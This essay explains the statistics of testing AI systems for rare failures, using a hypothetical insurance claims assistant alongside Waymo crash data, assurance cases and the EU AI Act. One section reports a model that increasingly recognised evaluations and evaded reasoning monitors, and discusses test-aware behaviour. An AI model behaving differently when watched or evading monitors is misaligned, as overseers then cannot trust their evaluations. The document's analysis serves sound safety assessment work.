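The tester can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on situations where a serious failure could occur. Suppose 1% of claims concern expired policies. If the tester runs 3,000 such claims and the assistant pays none of them, it wrongly pays at most 0.1% of expired-policy claims, or about 10 in every million claims overall. The overall figure holds only if the 1% estimate is right.

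### The arguments of 1993

Some systems need failure rates too low for any feasible number of tests to demonstrate. The usual example is a requirement that an airliner's critical systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

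In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. With ten copies of the system running continuously, it would take an average of 114,000 years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

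Fixing faults during testing doesn't make the method work. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which removing six bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and the ones that remain rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failures can show that it hasn't.

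They also worked out what a tester should expect after a period without failures, if the tester has no other information about the system. The chance of getting through a further m tests after n passes is about

n ÷ (n + m)

After 3,000 passes, the assistant has an even chance of deciding all of the next 3,000 claims correctly, and a 0.3% chance of deciding all of the next million correctly. A tester needs strong evidence from outside the tests to justify a more optimistic forecast.

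Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. A system that receives one input a day, but takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. The claims assistant is closer to this case, since the insurer can run thousands of test claims at once. The bottleneck is that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli mention in passing. At ten minutes per claim, a claims handler would need about 12 weeks to check 3,000 claims. Showing an error rate below one in a million would take 3 million claims and more than 200 years of checking. A failure that a program can recognise, such as a payment on an expired policy, is much quicker to count.

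### Driverless cars as a real case

Driverless cars are a good test of these arguments because their failures can be counted and compared with those of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

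If self-driving cars had a death rate 20% lower than human drivers', they would have to drive 11 billion miles to give a test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven about that first distance. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles and reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, a gap too large for chance alone to explain. The reduction for serious crashes was 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved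 In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but warns that the results depend on the method of comparison.

An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 compared with 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

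There is much less evidence on deaths. At the death rate in the RAND report, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo's record would fall just short of showing that its cars are as safe as human drivers by that measure.

An average over all these miles can also hide places where the cars do worse. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's overall result. And a count of crashes leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause one. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.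 Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, there were no collisions or injuries. These incidents would therefore not have added to the crash count, even if the analysis had continued past June.

The crash figures and the suspension are consistent. Waymo's cars have probably prevented many injuries, and they also mishandled a situation that a regulator considered serious. An insurer that counted only wrong payments would likewise miss other serious failures.

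### Whether the tests resemble real use

The 3 ÷ n limit applies to the mix of inputs that the tests came from. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it will receive in use, with the frequency of each kind. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the classifier's accuracy would be 90.7%, so both figures would be wrong for a customer there even though both testers ran their tests correctly.

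A change in the weather could make the claims assistant's test record misleading. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test claims involved floods. Passing all 30 puts the upper limit on the error rate for flood claims at about 10%. If a wet winter raises floods from 1% of claims to 20%, the overall error rate could be nearly 2%, or 20 times the limit the insurer thought it had established. The National Academies note that most learning methods assume a fixed mix of inputs, and that the mix inevitably changes in real applications.

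In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed writing the profile down. As in combinatorial testing, the tester lists the conditions that can occur and divides each into classes, such as strong, moderate and weak wind. The tester also specifies how common each class is and how the conditions influence each other. An algorithm then works out the probability of each combination, since specifying them all by hand would be unmanageable. Test cases drawn at random from the finished model appear about as often as they would in use. Wiesbrock's main example is automatic train operation, where the conditions include the track, the signals and the weather.

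A tester can apply the same model to tests that have already been run, by sorting them into the model's classes and weighting each class's results by its real frequency. Either of the two pet testers could have arrived at 90.7% this way. The method fails for any class with no tests, and the margin of error widens when a common class has only a few. Without these weights, a tester can't use combinatorial tests or deliberate attacks to estimate a failure rate.

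In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. A system that misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people averages about one in 100 million if the two groups are equally common. The tester therefore has to prove that the system meets the limit for each group, which takes a full set of tests per group.

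The obvious objection is that nobody knows the true profile of an open environment. Wiesbrock answers that a rough model is better than none, and that writing it down lets a customer or auditor dispute it. That seems right, but the calculated limit is only as accurate as the model, and the usual confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the model.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

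Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list other conditions that statistical testing has to meet. The test environment must reproduce the real one, and the test oracle, which marks each result as a pass or a fail, must be correct. If the insurer's judge overlooks 30% of wrong decisions, 3,000 apparent passes put the limit on the failure rate at 0.14% instead of 0.1%. The future must also be like the past, but software updates, new security threats and data that builds up over time can make it different.

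Retraining violates this last condition, as the differences between equally accurate models suggest. If the insurer updates its assistant every month, it never gathers more than a month's evidence about any one version. The old version's record gives some reason for optimism about the new one, but the insurer can't add the two counts together. Waymo's total has the same weakness to the extent that the company changed its software over those 271 million miles.

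Testers of language models also have to ask whether the model behaves the same outside tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

If the assistant recognises half of the 3,000 tests and is always careful when it does, only the other 1,500 are evidence about ordinary use, so the limit doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, the record establishes no limit. The tester can't just discard the recognised tests, because the assistant may recognise a test without mentioning it. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help either. The best remedy for the insurer is to run the assistant on live claims while staff make the real decisions, so that the inputs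 contain no clue that it is being tested.

This problem is probably small for routine burst-pipe claims, which look much the same in a test as in use. It is more serious for tests of sabotage or fraud, where the scenario itself can reveal to the model that it is being tested. A model can also mistake real use for a test, as in the 2026 security incidents, when models treated real companies as part of an exercise.

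### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Pass or fail is a crude measurement because it doesn't record how likely the system was to fail. An assistant with a 99.9999% chance of rejecting a claim and one with a 60% chance may both pass the same test. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test.

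For each prompt, they estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour by repeated sampling or calculate it from the model's token probabilities. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. Its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold.

Suppose the tester takes claims that the assistant ought to reject and calculates the probability of "pay" for each. The numbers are invented.

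| Claims | Highest probability of "pay" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The exponent falls from 8 to 6, and the forecast assumes that it keeps falling by the same factor of 0.75, to 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5. In practice the tester would fit the line to many of the highest values, because two points are too few to rely on. Running each of the first 1,000 claims once would almost certainly have produced no failures and no warning.

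Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The 1993 arguments only partly apply to these forecasts, because they assumed that testers learn only whether the system failed. But the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same mix as earlier ones, which isn't true when a fraudster discovers a trick that was absent from last year's claims. The insurer also needs access to token probabilities, because it couldn't measure a chance of one in 100 million by repeated sampling.

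### The case for an assurance case

Airliners do meet their reliability requirements, and regulators approve them without 100,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers supply other evidence by examining how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. The engineers present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

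Failure-free testing justifies a longer prediction when engineers already have reason to believe the system has no faults. If they are 95% confident of this after examining the design, n hours without a failure justify expecting about another 10n. Without that prior confidence, the same n hours give only even odds of another n. The engineers also don't need to justify the system's whole lifetime before it enters service. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and experience from the first year then helps justify operating for a second. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

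They don't think this works for a learned model. The prior confidence comes from near-complete understanding of the design, which nobody has for a large neural network. They therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand and check. The assurance case then rests mainly on the guards.

In an assurance case for one property of the claims assistant, the overall claim might be that the insurer won't pay for damage that happened after a policy expired.

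| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool blocks any claim dated after the policy ended | Code review and unit tests | Someone adds another way to make payments |
| The database holds the correct end date | Daily comparison with cancellation records | A policy cancelled at noon stays active until the overnight update |
| The date of the damage is correct | 3,000 claims on which the model read the date correctly | A new claim form, or a claimant who lies |

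The exercise shows that the guard depends on the model, because the model reads the date of the damage from the customer's account. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this dependence as the central difficulty with guards. In their main example, a driverless car, ordinary code can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but only if a learned component has detected the pedestrian. The insurer can avoid the problem by asking customers to enter the date in a separate field, although they may enter a false one.

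Bloomfield and Rushby also insist that evidence must support a useful claim. The statement "We carried out a penetration test to this standard" only reports that a test was done. The assurance case also needs the claim that a certain kind of fault is absent, and a reason to believe it. They consider red-teaming, the main way developers currently assess catastrophic risks, far too weak for risks as large as the developers describe.

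### Staged release and monitoring

Others reply that only real use is a large enough test to matter, and that waiting for proof also does harm. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra argues that holding back imperfect cars leaves worse human drivers on the road, and that early deployment may improve the technology faster. She calls widespread deployment "the true test". Ten thousand cars driving continuously would cover 275 million miles in six weeks. In their report, Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change on a planned schedule as evidence comes in.

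The insurer could follow this approach by letting each stage of the release handle as many claims as the tests and all earlier stages combined. After n correct decisions, the limit on the error rate is 3 ÷ n, so even at that limit the next n claims would contain about three errors on average. Starting from 3,000 test claims, the insurer would pass a million after nine stages. If it found errors, it would investigate them and slow down.

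Monitoring can track warning signs before a serious failure occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby support using safety performance indicators, which track whether the smaller claims in an assurance case still hold. For a car, one indicator might be how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. For the assistant, it might be how often a payment goes out without the agent having read the policy. California's objection to Waymo's behaviour on freeways similarly concerned warning signs rather than injuries.

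Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with the safety researcher Philip Koopman less than it first appears. They accept staged release only when there is already justified confidence in the system. Koopman rejects bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and warns that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that this is acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable. They also cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults improves long-run safety, even when the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running.

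The most important factors are how much damage a failure does and whether anyone will notice it. A customer whose claim is wrongly rejected will probably complain, but one who is wrongly paid probably won't, so the insurer has to audit a random sample of payments. With that audit in place, staged release is a reasonable way to deal with £1,000 mistakes. But the insurer shouldn't rely on it to discover that one hidden instruction can empty the payment account, so it needs a payment limit in ordinary code before the first live claim.

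### What standards and law require

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, although another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

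Two international documents deal specifically with testing AI. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, from 2020, describes methods such as metamorphic testing and neuron coverage. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification from 2025, covers how to apply the general software-testing standards to AI systems. It belongs to the newer ISO/IEC 42119 series, which has a planned part on red-teaming. Following either document is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

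The European Union's AI Act imposes duties mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. They must also take appropriate measures against threats such as poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires providers to test the systems before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and Article 72 requires them to monitor the systems afterwards. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so each provider has to justify its own.

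The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were behind schedule. A provider should therefore check which date applies to its system. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not household claims, so Article 15 would probably not cover the claims assistant even if the insurer operated in the EU.

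Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer explicit safety goals and assurance cases to the codes of practice that EU rules envisage for general-purpose models. They argue that other industries made this change after learning that assurance has to start from the hazards of a particular system in a particular place.
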